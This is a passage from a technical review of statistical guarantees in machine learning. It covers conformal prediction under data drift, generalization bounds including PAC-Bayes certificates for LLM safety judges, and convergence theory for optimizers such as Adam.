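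Barber and colleagues asked whether the problem would remain if the guarantee were weakened to 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. Ordinary conformal prediction provides this guarantee if the user sets its overall coverage to 99.5%. Its intervals then miss for 0.5% of the population, and even if all the misses fall within a single group of the smallest size, they affect only 5% of that group. But 99.5% intervals are usually much wider than 95% ones. Their main theorem is that, when the features are continuous, no method can do essentially better than this crude solution on expected interval length.

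The trouble is that "every" includes groups no one would think of. If the hospital names its groups in advance, such as men under 25, it can calibrate separately within each one and get the full guarantee there. Each group then needs at least 19 calibration examples of its own for 95% coverage. The paper also gives a method for richer collections of overlapping groups, such as all patients who resemble a given one. The method's intervals stay reasonably narrow if the collection's VC dimension is small compared with the number of calibration examples in the smallest group.

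### When the data drift

Calibration examples come from the past, and users want predictions about the future. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, bound how much coverage this can cost. They measure drift by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If the examples are independent but their distributions differ, the coverage lost is at most

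$$\frac{2}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_{TV}(Z_i,\,Z_{n+1}),$$

where $Z_{n+1}$ is the new example. If each of 99 calibration examples is at a distance of 0.02 from the new one, the loss is at most 4 points, so 90% intervals still cover at least 86% of cases. At a distance of 0.46 the bound is vacuous, since it allows a loss of more than 90 points.

A more general version of the bound also holds for dependent data, so the theorem needs no assumption about the data. But the bound is only useful if the distances are small, and the user has to assume they are, because nobody can measure them without knowing the true answers for the new cases. The bound also holds with distances between scores, which may be much smaller than distances between whole examples. Drift in a feature that the model ignores may then leave the bound unchanged.

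The method in the same paper lets users give less weight to calibration examples they trust less. A user who expects gradual drift might give the latest example a weight of 0.99, the one before it 0.99², and so on. If each step back in time adds at most ε to the distance, the loss in coverage is at most 200ε, or 2 percentage points for ε = 0.0001. After a sudden change $k$ steps ago, the loss is at most $0.99^k$, which is about 37 percentage points after 100 steps and 5 after 300. The user must fix the weights before seeing the data, and down-weighting old examples leaves less information for setting the threshold.

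To test the idea, Barber and colleagues predicted how much electricity passed between two Australian states from 1996 to 1999. They used a version of conformal prediction that refits the model instead of splitting the data, and aimed for 90% coverage. Ordinary conformal prediction reached 85.2%, with a long stretch far below the target. Shuffling the records raised this to 89.9%. With the records in their original order, weighting raised coverage to 89.0%. Also giving recent records more weight in the regression brought it to 89.3%, with narrower intervals than the ordinary method.

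Researchers often build benchmarks by splitting a dataset at random into calibration and test examples, which makes the two exchangeable, as with the shuffled records. Coverage on such a test set will be close to 90% unless the code has a bug, regardless of coverage after deployment. To learn whether exchangeability holds in use, researchers have to measure coverage on data collected later or elsewhere.

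Weighting did less well on votes in the 2020 US presidential election. The researchers used 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone to predict the change in the Democratic vote in 1,957 counties further west, a rough imitation of election night. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 74.3% of the western counties, against a target of 90%. Giving more weight to counties with a similar population in 2016 raised coverage to 82.0%, or 84.0% when the regression used the weights too.

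### Correcting a known shift

Weighting the calibration data restores the full guarantee if the user knows exactly how the inputs have changed. Tibshirani and colleagues consider covariate shift, in which the distribution of the inputs changes but the relation between inputs and answers stays the same. Suppose a quarter of the calibration patients are over 70, but half of the new patients are, and the two age groups are otherwise unchanged. Each older calibration patient then gets a weight of 0.50/0.25 = 2, and each younger one 0.50/0.75 = 2/3. In general, the weight $w(x)$ is the frequency of $x$ among new cases divided by its frequency in the calibration data.

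The new patient also gets a weight, and the method treats the patient's unknown score as infinite. The threshold is the smallest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 90% of the total. Coverage is again at least 90%, by the rank argument with unequal probabilities.

The weighted guarantee fails if the second hospital also discharges patients earlier, because that changes the relation between inputs and answers. The calibration data must include every kind of patient the model will be used on, since weighting can't make up for patients who are absent. The user must also know the ratio, or estimate it by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones.

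In a test on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, ordinary split conformal prediction averaged 90.2% coverage without shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting restored coverage to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. This was an easy test, however, because there were only five inputs and the researchers created the shift by resampling, so the relation between inputs and noise level could not change.

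### Coverage measured on language models

Text is much harder to reweight. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) consider it infeasible to estimate the ratio directly for prompts, because the space of possible texts is so large. The estimated ratios can also be so uneven that the new prompt's weight far outweighs all the others. The set then contains every answer, which makes it valid but useless.

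They measured coverage without a correction, using 16 open language models and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers many academic subjects. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects, with a coverage target of 90%. For every model, coverage fell well below 90% on some pairs, and for several models it missed the target on more than half of them.

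Their remedy converts each question into 384 numbers that represent its meaning and estimates the weights from those numbers. It also replaces the new question's weight with the largest weight of any calibration question, so that the new question can't dominate the rest. Median coverage rose for all 16 models, but the sets became somewhat larger. The method replaces the exact guarantee with a bound similar to that of Barber and colleagues, which also depends on distances that nobody can measure without the right answers.

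A shift in the data does not always lower average coverage. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) includes a test on detecting hallucinations, false statements that a language model presents as fact. When the mix of subpopulations changed, the average coverage of ordinary conformal prediction stayed near its target, though its results varied more than those of a method designed for such changes.

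Coverage can also collapse when the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only how eight small language models ran. They tested twelve configurations that varied in temperature, which controls how strongly a model concentrates its probability on its most likely answer, and quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. They fixed one low-temperature configuration for deployment and calibrated on each of the twelve, aiming for 90% coverage. The table shows average coverage over the eight models on three benchmarks.

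| Benchmark | Calibrated on the deployed configuration | Average over the other eleven | Worst of the other eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

An example shows how temperature can do this. Suppose calibration at temperature 1 gives a threshold of 0.85, so the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 15%. On one question, the model gives a wrong answer 60%, the right answer 20% and two others 10% each, so the right answer is in the set. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. The wrong answer now gets 86% and the right one just under 10%, so the right answer drops out of the set. The answers are ranked as before, but the threshold was set using scores from temperature 1, and the new scores no longer match those.

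On DBpedia-14, a text-classification benchmark, average coverage under mismatched calibration ranged from 79.5% for one model to 94.6% for another. Doula and Mühlhäuser found no ordering of the configurations that would let a user predict how bad a mismatch will be.

Operators can correct for this kind of shift because they know which configurations they might use. They can recalibrate after every change, or calibrate on all twelve configurations and use the largest threshold. Using the largest threshold restored coverage in nearly every case but made the sets larger. Operators cannot make a similar list of the ways users' questions will change.

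## Generalization bounds for neural networks: from empty to informative

Conformal prediction and the test-set bound both need labelled examples that were not used in training. Labels cost money, and each example held back for checking leaves one fewer to learn from. A generalization bound needs no held-out examples. It limits a model's risk using its error on the training data, plus an allowance for the freedom the method had to fit that data. For a long time, this allowance was so large for neural networks that the bounds were empty. Some bounds are now informative, but that does not settle whether they can replace a test set.

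### Counting the possible models

Take a finite class $H$ of models, fixed before anyone sees the data. For any one of them, Hoeffding's inequality gives a probability of at most $e^{-2nt^2}$ that the risk exceeds the training error by $t$ or more. But a learning method picks its model after seeing the data, and it may pick the one whose training error is most flattering. The bound is safe only if it holds for every model in the class at once, which theorists call uniform convergence. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so

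$$\Pr\big(\text{some } h\in H \text{ has } R(h)-\hat R(h)\ge t\big)\le |H|\,e^{-2nt^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for $t$ gives the finite-class bound, also called the Occam bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every $h$ in $H$ satisfies

$$R(h)\le\hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The allowance grows only logarithmically with the size of the class, so it is small even for a class of a million models, as in the earlier example.

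Neural networks are far too large even for this bound. A network with one million 16-bit parameters takes up 16 million bits, so there are $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ possible models, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 11.1 million. With 50,000 training examples, the allowance is about 10.5, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing the allowance to 0.05 would take 2.2 billion examples.

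Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, point out that a network's VC dimension is usually at least its number of parameters, so bounds based on it need at least as many examples as parameters to be informative. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the bound is already vacuous for a network with 72 units in its first layer.

One reply is that training never comes near most of those $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ models. If the models it can reach form a much smaller and simpler class, a bound for that class might be useful.

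### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues made this reply hard to defend with an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They trained standard networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images, then replaced every training label with a random one and trained again with the same settings.

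With the true labels, a network of 1.65 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 85.75% on the test images. With random labels, it still reached 100% on the training images but only 9.78% on the test images, no better than guessing. Training on the random labels took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, with a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger network matched 95.20% of the random labels.

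A bound that depends only on the architecture, the training procedure and the number of examples has the same value for both runs. Random labels produced a 90-point gap between training and test error, so that value must be at least 90 points for the bound to hold, even though the gap with true labels was 14.

This rules out several classical explanations of generalization. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of models can match random labels, and here it is close to its maximum of 1. Uniform stability measures the most that replacing one training example can change the loss, over all possible datasets, so it does not depend on the actual labels. Regularization, which discourages complicated fits, does not explain the result either, because the network generalized well without it, although two common forms raised test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%.

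*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this rules out a small reachable class. If the class were simple, training error would be close to risk. Random labels force the risk up, so the training error would have been high too. It was almost zero, so the class is not simple, yet the method generalizes well on real labels.

### Bounds that grow with more data

Bounds could still be informative, because they may also depend on the data and on the trained network. Theorists began to replace the number of parameters with quantities such as the size of the weights or how far they moved from their random starting values. The weights might move less when a network learns a real pattern than when it memorizes noise.

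Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, measured how such bounds change with the amount of data. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, stopping each run once the network classified 99% of its training examples correctly by a fixed margin. As the training set grew, test error fell roughly in proportion to $n^{-0.43}$, while the bounds rose at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. Ten times the data cut the error by a factor of about 2.7 and multiplied the bounds by at least 4.8. The bounds contain the product of the layers' norms, which measure how much each layer can stretch its input. This product grew roughly in proportion to $n$, which outweighed the division by $\sqrt n$. The distance the weights travelled during training grew more slowly, but still at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$. Larger batches (more examples per training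 step) made the bounds behave better.

Nagarajan and Kolter then proved that in some settings no refinement of this kind can work. Even if the bound covers only the models that training actually returns, all of which have a risk below some small ε, the tightest possible uniform convergence bound is at least 1 − ε. It is this loose because it must hold for all these models on the same dataset. In their examples, for nearly every dataset there is a model, trained on some other equally plausible dataset, that misclassifies every point in it. That model's decision boundary has tiny flaws that new examples almost never hit, but every point in this dataset falls on one.

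These examples are constructed, and the proof does not rule out that uniform convergence works when training includes explicit regularization. But it shows that a network can generalize well even when uniform convergence cannot be used to prove that it does.

Stability has since regained some of its usefulness. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) uses formal verification software to limit how much the trained model could change if one example in the actual training set were replaced. Because the calculation uses the actual data, the random-label objection doesn't apply to it directly. The resulting bounds are orders of magnitude tighter than earlier, equally rigorous ones, on problems up to the size of a classification layer on top of a large language model. The main theorem limits the average gap across training sets that could have been drawn,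 so it gives a user with one trained model weaker assurance than a test set would.

### Do the measures at least rank networks correctly?

A bound that is ten times too large could still be useful if it were lower for networks that generalize better. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested whether 40 complexity measures, some from theorems and some from earlier experiments, followed this pattern. They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The networks differed in batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimizer.

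Jiang and colleagues first checked, for every pair of networks, whether the one with the higher complexity also had the larger gap between training and test error. Their basic score is Kendall's τ, the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked wrongly, which runs from −1 to 1. This score can easily mislead, because a measure that tracks depth perfectly and is otherwise random would get 0.362, although it contains no information about why one network generalizes better than another of the same depth. They therefore also computed τ within small groups of networks that differ in a single setting, and averaged the results over all seven settings. The depth-tracking measure gets only 0.11 on this second score.

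Many measures based on the size of the weights did worse than chance. One of them, the product of the layers' norms, comes from a well-known bound and had a strong negative correlation with the real gap. Measures of sharpness, which reflect how quickly the error rises when the weights are perturbed, performed best. PAC-Bayes bounds, which the next part explains, belong to this group.

However, an average can hide bad failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020), by Dziugaite and others, tested 24 of these measures in many experimental environments, with 1.6 million ranking evaluations in total. Each measure always predicted the direction of change wrongly in at least one environment. On SVHN alone, some measures were fairly reliable in 90% of the environments. *Position* (2025) still describes many generalization measures for deep learning as fragile.

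So a user can't tell from these measures which of two networks will do better on new data. Researchers found this out by training thousands of networks and measuring each one's error on held-out images, so they needed a benchmark to learn which parts of the theory to trust.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

The Occam bound treats all models in the class alike. PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, let the user favour some models over others. Before seeing the data, the user chooses a prior $P$, a probability distribution over models. After training, the user chooses a second distribution $Q$, the posterior, which concentrates on models that fit the data. The theorem concerns a randomized predictor that draws a new model from $Q$ for each prediction. The allowance depends on how far $Q$ has moved from $P$, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

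$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}\Big[\ln\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}\Big].$$

The divergence is zero if $Q$ equals $P$. If $Q$ is $P$ restricted to a region with a thousandth of the prior probability, it is ln 1000, or about 6.9.

The proof begins with the step behind Hoeffding's inequality. Write $\Delta(h)=R(h)-\hat R(h)$ for the gap of a model $h$. For a fixed model and any positive λ, the average of $e^{\lambda\Delta(h)}$ over possible datasets is at most $e^{\lambda^2/8n}$. The user chose $P$ without looking at the data, so the same is true on average for models drawn from $P$. Markov's inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

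$$\mathbb E_{h\sim P}\big[e^{\lambda\Delta(h)}\big]\le\frac{e^{\lambda^2/8n}}{\delta}.$$

A general inequality due to Donsker and Varadhan carries this over from $P$ to any other distribution $Q$:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}[\Delta(h)]\le\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\mathbb E_{h\sim P}\big[e^{\lambda\Delta(h)}\big].$$

Putting the two together and dividing by λ yields

$$\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}[R(h)]\le\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}[\hat R(h)]+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda}{8n}.$$

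The best λ depends on $Q$, and therefore on the data, but the proof needs λ to be fixed beforehand. A more careful argument removes λ at the price of a small extra logarithm. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give the result in this form for losses between 0 and 1:

$$\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}[R(h)]\le\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}[\hat R(h)]+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

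The inequality holds for all $Q$ at once, so the user is free to search for the $Q$ that makes the right-hand side smallest.

Dziugaite and Roy did this. They suspected that ordinary training finds good networks only in large regions of weights that perform nearly as well. In such a region $Q$ can be broad, which keeps the divergence small. They centred $Q$ on the trained weights, gave each weight its own amount of random noise, and adjusted both the weights and the noise to minimize the bound. On a two-class version of MNIST, their bounds on the error were between 16% and 22%. These were the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more parameters than training examples.

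Dziugaite and Roy showed that a bound of this kind can be informative, but 16% was much looser than the roughly 3% bounds computed from held-out data for the same networks, and so less useful for choosing a digit classifier. The theorem also applies directly only to the noisy network produced by the second optimization, not to the one produced by ordinary training.

### Compression bounds

If $Q$ puts all its weight on a single model $h$, the predictor is deterministic and the divergence is $\ln(1/P(h))$, where $P(h)$ is the prior probability of $h$. Compression bounds assign higher prior probability to models with shorter descriptions.

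The user first fixes a code, which is a file format for models in which no complete file is the beginning of another. Write $|h|$ for the number of bits in the file for model $h$. For any such code, the numbers $2^{-|h|}$ add up to at most 1, a fact known as Kraft's inequality. The user can therefore divide up the total failure probability δ by giving model $h$ the share $\delta\,2^{-|h|}$. Repeating the Occam argument with these unequal shares gives, for all models at once,

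$$R(h)\le\hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{|h|\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The million-parameter network still has an allowance of 10.5 if its file needs 16 million bits. A shorter file lowers the allowance, and the file can be shorter because the program that reads it can contain anything fixed independently of the training examples, including an entire pretrained language model. The file only needs to describe the changes made in response to those examples.

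Choosing a prompt is an extreme case, since the model's weights do not change at all. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, searched for a prompt that would make Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash detect hate speech. Their prior was the probability that a language model assigns to the prompt's text after a short introduction to the task. The search minimized the bound and selected "Is this hate speech?", whose probability corresponds to a description of about 25 bits. This prompt was wrong on 13.1% of the 160 examples it was tried on during the search. The bound on its error was 46.8% at 90% confidence, and its error on test data was 11.2%.

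A search for accuracy alone found a much longer prompt, about 120 bits. Its test error was 14.1%, and the bound on its error was above 100%, or 95% when recalculated as though the search had tried it on all 160 examples. In this case the shorter prompt also did better on new data. But at 90% confidence, a bound from 160 held-out examples would have been only 8.5 points above the measured error of either prompt.

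### Certificates for safety judges

The most practical use of these bounds so far is in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026). A safety judge is a language model that classifies another model's prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Its classifications determine what is blocked, usually with no guarantee of how often they are wrong. An organization with its own safety rules has to adapt a general-purpose judge to them, and it may have only a few hundred labelled examples to do so.

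Lamb and colleagues adapted five judges, two from the Llama Guard 3 family and three from Qwen3Guard, with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Their procedure is as follows:

1. Freeze the judge and train a small add-on, called an adaptor, by ordinary fine-tuning.
2. Round the adaptor's numbers to a few bits each.
3. Compress the result without loss and count the bits, adding up to five to record which of the tested configurations won.
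4. Measure the error of the compressed judge on the same examples that trained it.
5. Combine the error and the number of bits in a PAC-Bayes bound.

They use a bound that is related to the square-root formula but tighter, about 1.5 points lower on average. They call the result a certificate, and it holds with 95% confidence.

The bound depends on the adaptor's size. The usual kind, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix, and its files took between 0.8 and 28 million bits on the largest benchmark. Lamb and colleagues introduce a variant, LoRA-GT, which builds on an earlier design that trains as little as one number per layer. That number sets the strength of a fixed random change to all the weight matrices in the layer. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard has 32 layers, so at 2 bits per layer the numbers take 64 bits. Earlier practice also stored a 16-bit scale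 for every layer, for a total of 576 bits. LoRA-GT uses one scale for the whole network, which reduces the total to 80 bits.

The table shows the results on four safety benchmarks, with the range over the five judges. Test errors are for the compressed adaptors.

| Benchmark | Training examples | Test error, LoRA | Test error, LoRA-GT | Certificate, LoRA-GT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 8.7–11.2% | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% |
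| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 8.0–11.6% | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 10.6–11.8% | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.0–14.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% |

Standard LoRA had a vacuous certificate in every case. Even with the 300,567 examples of BeaverTails, the square-root formula adds 0.96 to the error for a file of 0.8 million bits. Switching to LoRA-GT brought the BeaverTails certificates down from 1.000 to between 0.169 and 0.226, and some are within a percentage point of the measured test error. LoRA-GT also had the tightest certificates in all 40 combinations of judge, benchmark and loss. (The second loss, the Brier score, is the squared error of the predicted probability, so it reflects how well calibrated the judge is.)

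The drawback is a less accurate judge. On BeaverTails, LoRA-GT's test error was 2.1 to 6.7 points higher than LoRA's. Lamb and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as generally slight, but it was often larger on the other benchmarks. It was largest for the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard on Aegis, where error rose from 11.8% to 28.2%. LoRA's errors are slightly understated, because the table reports whichever LoRA setting did best on the test data. Most of the loss was present before the rounding, so it comes from training so few parameters.

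A user who wants to keep the more accurate model can sometimes certify it indirectly. If a large network is wrong on some input, either a small certified model is wrong on it too or the two disagree. The large network's risk is therefore at most the small model's risk plus the rate of disagreement, which can be measured without labels. Bazinet and colleagues build their bounds on this idea and apply them to unmodified networks, including the language model GPT-2. If the small model has a certificate of 17% and the two models disagree on 5% of 10,000 fresh unlabelled inputs, the large network's error is at most about 23%, with 90% confidence overall. The method again requires held-out data, though unlabelled, and the large network's bound is still higher than the small model's.

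### Would a test set have done better?

For the 80-bit adaptor and the 792 examples of Egida, the square-root formula adds 0.19 to the measured error, or about 0.20 if the file also records its own length. If the same examples had been held out from training, Hoeffding's inequality would have added only 0.04.

That comparison is a little unfair, because an organization with 792 examples can't hold out all of them and still train. But by the same formulas, 36 held-out examples are enough to match the allowance of 0.20. Lamb and colleagues used sharper bounds for both methods. In their experiments, held-out data gave the tighter guarantee once it made up around 10% of the examples on Egida and OpenAI Moderation, and around 1% on Aegis. With less held-out data, the training-data certificate was tighter, by as much as 27 points on Egida. On BeaverTails the two were always within 3 points of each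 other.

The paper's test sets lead to the same conclusion. For the largest Qwen3Guard judge on BeaverTails, standard LoRA had a test error of 14.1% on 33,396 examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, this guarantees an error of at most about 15%, even after allowing for the choice among six LoRA settings. The certificate for LoRA-GT on the same judge was 16.9%. On Egida, with only 196 test examples, the test-set guarantee for LoRA is about 21%, while the certificate for LoRA-GT is about 36%. Standard LoRA was the better adaptor even though its certificate was vacuous, and a modest test set is enough to prove a better guarantee for it than the certificate gives for LoRA-GT.

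Some test-set bounds are tighter than Hoeffding's inequality. For a loss of 0 or 1, the number of errors on a test set follows a binomial distribution, so a tester can find the largest risk at which the observed number of errors or fewer would still have a probability of at least 5%. If a model makes 2 errors on 30 test examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of 29% on its risk. The Chernoff bound, which is tighter when errors are rare, gives 23%, and the binomial calculation gives 19.5%.

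In *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021) compared PAC-Bayes with test-set bounds on datasets of 30 to 60 examples. PAC-Bayes should have its greatest advantage there, because holding out even one example hurts training. They used artificial classification problems with a single input, simple enough for them to optimize the prior, the learning method and the form of the bound together. With this optimization, PAC-Bayes was competitive with the Chernoff bound, but the binomial test-set bound still gave better guarantees.

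Foong and colleagues also found a mathematical reason. Many different PAC-Bayes bounds come from one general theorem with an adjustable function in it. If training leaves $Q$ equal to $P$, the data have had no influence, and the bound should ideally match the best test-set bound, which is the binomial one. They show that no choice of the function achieves this. At best, the theorem could give the Chernoff bound, so matching the binomial bound would take a new kind of proof.

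One defense of training-data bounds is that they save scarce data. They do, but in the experiments they save only a tenth of a dataset of 800 examples, and a much smaller share of a larger one. The defense is strongest for someone with so few labels that even 80 matter, but that person will get a certificate of about 36%.

The other reply is that a test-set bound can't show why a model generalizes, because it depends only on the number of errors and the number of examples. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) rely on this argument in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*. They bound the risk of a frozen language model by counting the internal features that are active when it processes text. They concede that a plain Hoeffding bound on the same model would be tighter, but object that "it provides no structural insight". Lamb and colleagues argue similarly that the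 complexity of an adaptation governs how tight its certificate is, since in 39 of 40 cases the order of the certificates matched the order of the file lengths.

But file length is one of the two main inputs to the certificate, so a close match between the two is largely built in. The match would be evidence about generalization if the shorter adaptors also did better on new data, but they did worse. LoRA, with by far the longest files, had a lower test error than LoRA-GT for every judge on every benchmark. Choosing by certificate can mislead for the same reason. When Lamb and colleagues chose among nine settings of LoRA-GT for one judge on Egida, the setting with the best certificate had a test error of 20.4%, and the one that did best on held-out data had 16.8%. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the difference was under one percentage point.

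In *The shallow reality of 'deep learning theory'*, the AI alignment researcher Jesse Hoogland (2023) made a harsher version of this complaint. He wrote that generalization bounds "serve mainly as political benchmarks rather than a source of theoretical insight" and have no bearing on systems anyone cares about, and he recommended singular learning theory instead. Commenters answered that the test of any theory is whether it predicts properties of real networks before anyone has measured them, and one added that his preferred theory had not yet passed that test either. The charge of irrelevance is now hard to defend, because Lamb and colleagues certify the kind of judge that companies deploy. But the random-label experiment and the failures of the complexity measures still support Hoogland's claim that the bounds provide little theoretical insight.

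### When the certificate lapses

Like a test-set bound, a certificate covers one distribution of data. For a safety judge, that distribution depends on the model whose responses it checks, that model's settings and system prompt, and the prompts users send. If any of these changes, the certificate no longer applies. The BeaverTails certificates concern responses written by Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023. The Egida responses come from a mixture of ten open models, and the certificate for the mixture does not apply to any one of them alone.

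The pretrained judge adds no bits only because its weights are independent of the labelled examples. If its developers had trained it on the same public benchmark, the certificate would be invalid. Lamb and colleagues are not aware of any such overlap, but a user cannot check this from the certificate.

When the generator changes, Lamb and colleagues recommend labelling a sample of the new responses and recalculating the certificate for the existing adaptor. The adaptor was fixed before the new sample was collected, so the sample is a held-out test set. The ordinary test-set bound therefore applies, with no allowance for complexity, and the training-data bound is no longer needed.

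## Convergence theory for optimizers: false assumptions and accurate predictions

A generalization bound applies to whatever model training returns, but it is only useful if that model has a low training error. The optimizer, the part of a learning method that adjusts the weights, is used to find such a model. Theorists have proved many results about how quickly optimizers reduce training loss. Most of these results depend on assumptions that are false for neural networks, yet some of the formulas predict real training runs well.

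### Gradient descent and the assumptions behind its proofs

Let $F(w)$ be the average training loss of a network with weights $w$. The gradient $\nabla F(w)$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and its length measures how steep the rise is. Gradient descent repeatedly steps the other way:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\nabla F(w_t).$$

$\eta$ is the step size, or learning rate. The full gradient depends on every training example, so practitioners usually estimate it from a small random batch. This method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

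Most proofs assume convexity, smoothness or both. A function is convex if its graph never dips below any of its tangents:

$$F(u)\ge F(w)+\nabla F(w)\cdot(u-w)\quad\text{for all } u,w.$$

Convex functions are bowl-shaped, so any point with zero gradient is a global minimum. The loss of a neural network is not convex. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the network's predictions unchanged, so both versions have the same loss. If the loss were convex, averaging the weights of the two versions would give a network whose loss is no higher. But the two units in the averaged network are identical and act as one, and its loss is usually higher.

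A function is $L$-smooth if its gradient changes slowly:

$$\|\nabla F(u)-\nabla F(w)\|\le L\,\|u-w\|.$$

This limits the curvature to $L$. For gradient descent it implies

$$F(w_{t+1})\le F(w_t)-\eta\Big(1-\frac{\eta L}{2}\Big)\|\nabla F(w_t)\|^2,$$

which theorists call the descent lemma. If $\eta$ is below $2/L$, the loss falls at every step until the gradient is zero.

A convergence rate describes how fast the remaining error shrinks with the number of steps $T$. If $F$ is convex and $L$-smooth, gradient descent with $\eta=1/L$ ends within $LD^2/(2T)$ of the lowest loss, where $D$ is the distance from the starting point to the minimum. Taking ten times as many steps makes this bound ten times smaller. Without convexity, adding up the descent lemma over $T$ steps shows only that the smallest squared gradient norm along the way is at most $2L(F(w_0)-F_{\min})/T$. The optimizer gets close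 to a critical point, where the gradient is zero, but the loss there may still be high.

### Adam and the order of the quantifiers

Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014, has been the default optimizer for large networks for over a decade. For each weight, it keeps a running average of the gradient $g_t$ and another of its square:

$$m_t=\beta_1m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2.$$

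It then changes the weight by $-\alpha\,m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$. Dividing by $\sqrt{v_t}$ gives all weights steps of similar size, whether their gradients are large or small. The settings $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ control how far back the averages reach. At the usual $\beta_2=0.999$, the second average covers roughly the last thousand steps.

Kingma and Ba included a convergence proof when they introduced Adam. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019; first appeared in 2018) showed that the proof was wrong. The proof assumed that the effective step size $\alpha/\sqrt{v_t}$ never grows. But $v_t$, a moving average of squared gradients, falls as a large gradient fades from the average, and this raises the step size.

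Their counterexample is a game like Hedge's, in which the loss changes every round and a good learner's average regret goes to zero. The learner picks a number $x$ between −1 and 1. The losses cycle through $Cx$, $-x$ and $-x$, with $C>2$. The losses over three rounds add up to $(C-2)x$, so the best choice is −1. Reddi and colleagues set $\beta_1=0$ and $\beta_2=1/(1+C^2)$. For $C=10$, once the pattern has settled, Adam moves as follows.

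| Loss in the round | Gradient | $\sqrt{v_t}$ | Change in $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10x$ | 10 | 9.95 | −1.00α |
| $-x$ | −1 | 1.40 | +0.71α |
| $-x$ | −1 | 1.00 | +1.00α |

The division shrinks the one informative gradient from 10 to about 1, so the two small gradients outweigh it. Every three rounds, $x$ moves about 0.7α in the wrong direction, until it reaches +1, the worst point available. Plain gradient descent would move $x$ 8α in the right direction over the same three rounds.

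A $\beta_2$ of about 0.01 is far below the values people use, but Reddi and colleagues also proved that for any fixed settings with $\beta_1<\sqrt{\beta_2}$, there is a convex problem on which Adam's average regret does not go to zero. The default settings, $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.999$, meet this condition. The result also holds when the losses are drawn at random instead of following a fixed pattern. To fix this, they proposed AMSGrad, which uses the largest $v_t$ so far in its denominator, so the effective step size never grows. They proved a regret bound for AMSGrad on convex problems with bounded gradients.

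Practitioners kept using Adam. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, which also satisfy the condition under which Adam can fail to converge. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (2026) notes that Adam still appears to be more widely used than AMSGrad, despite AMSGrad's better guarantees.

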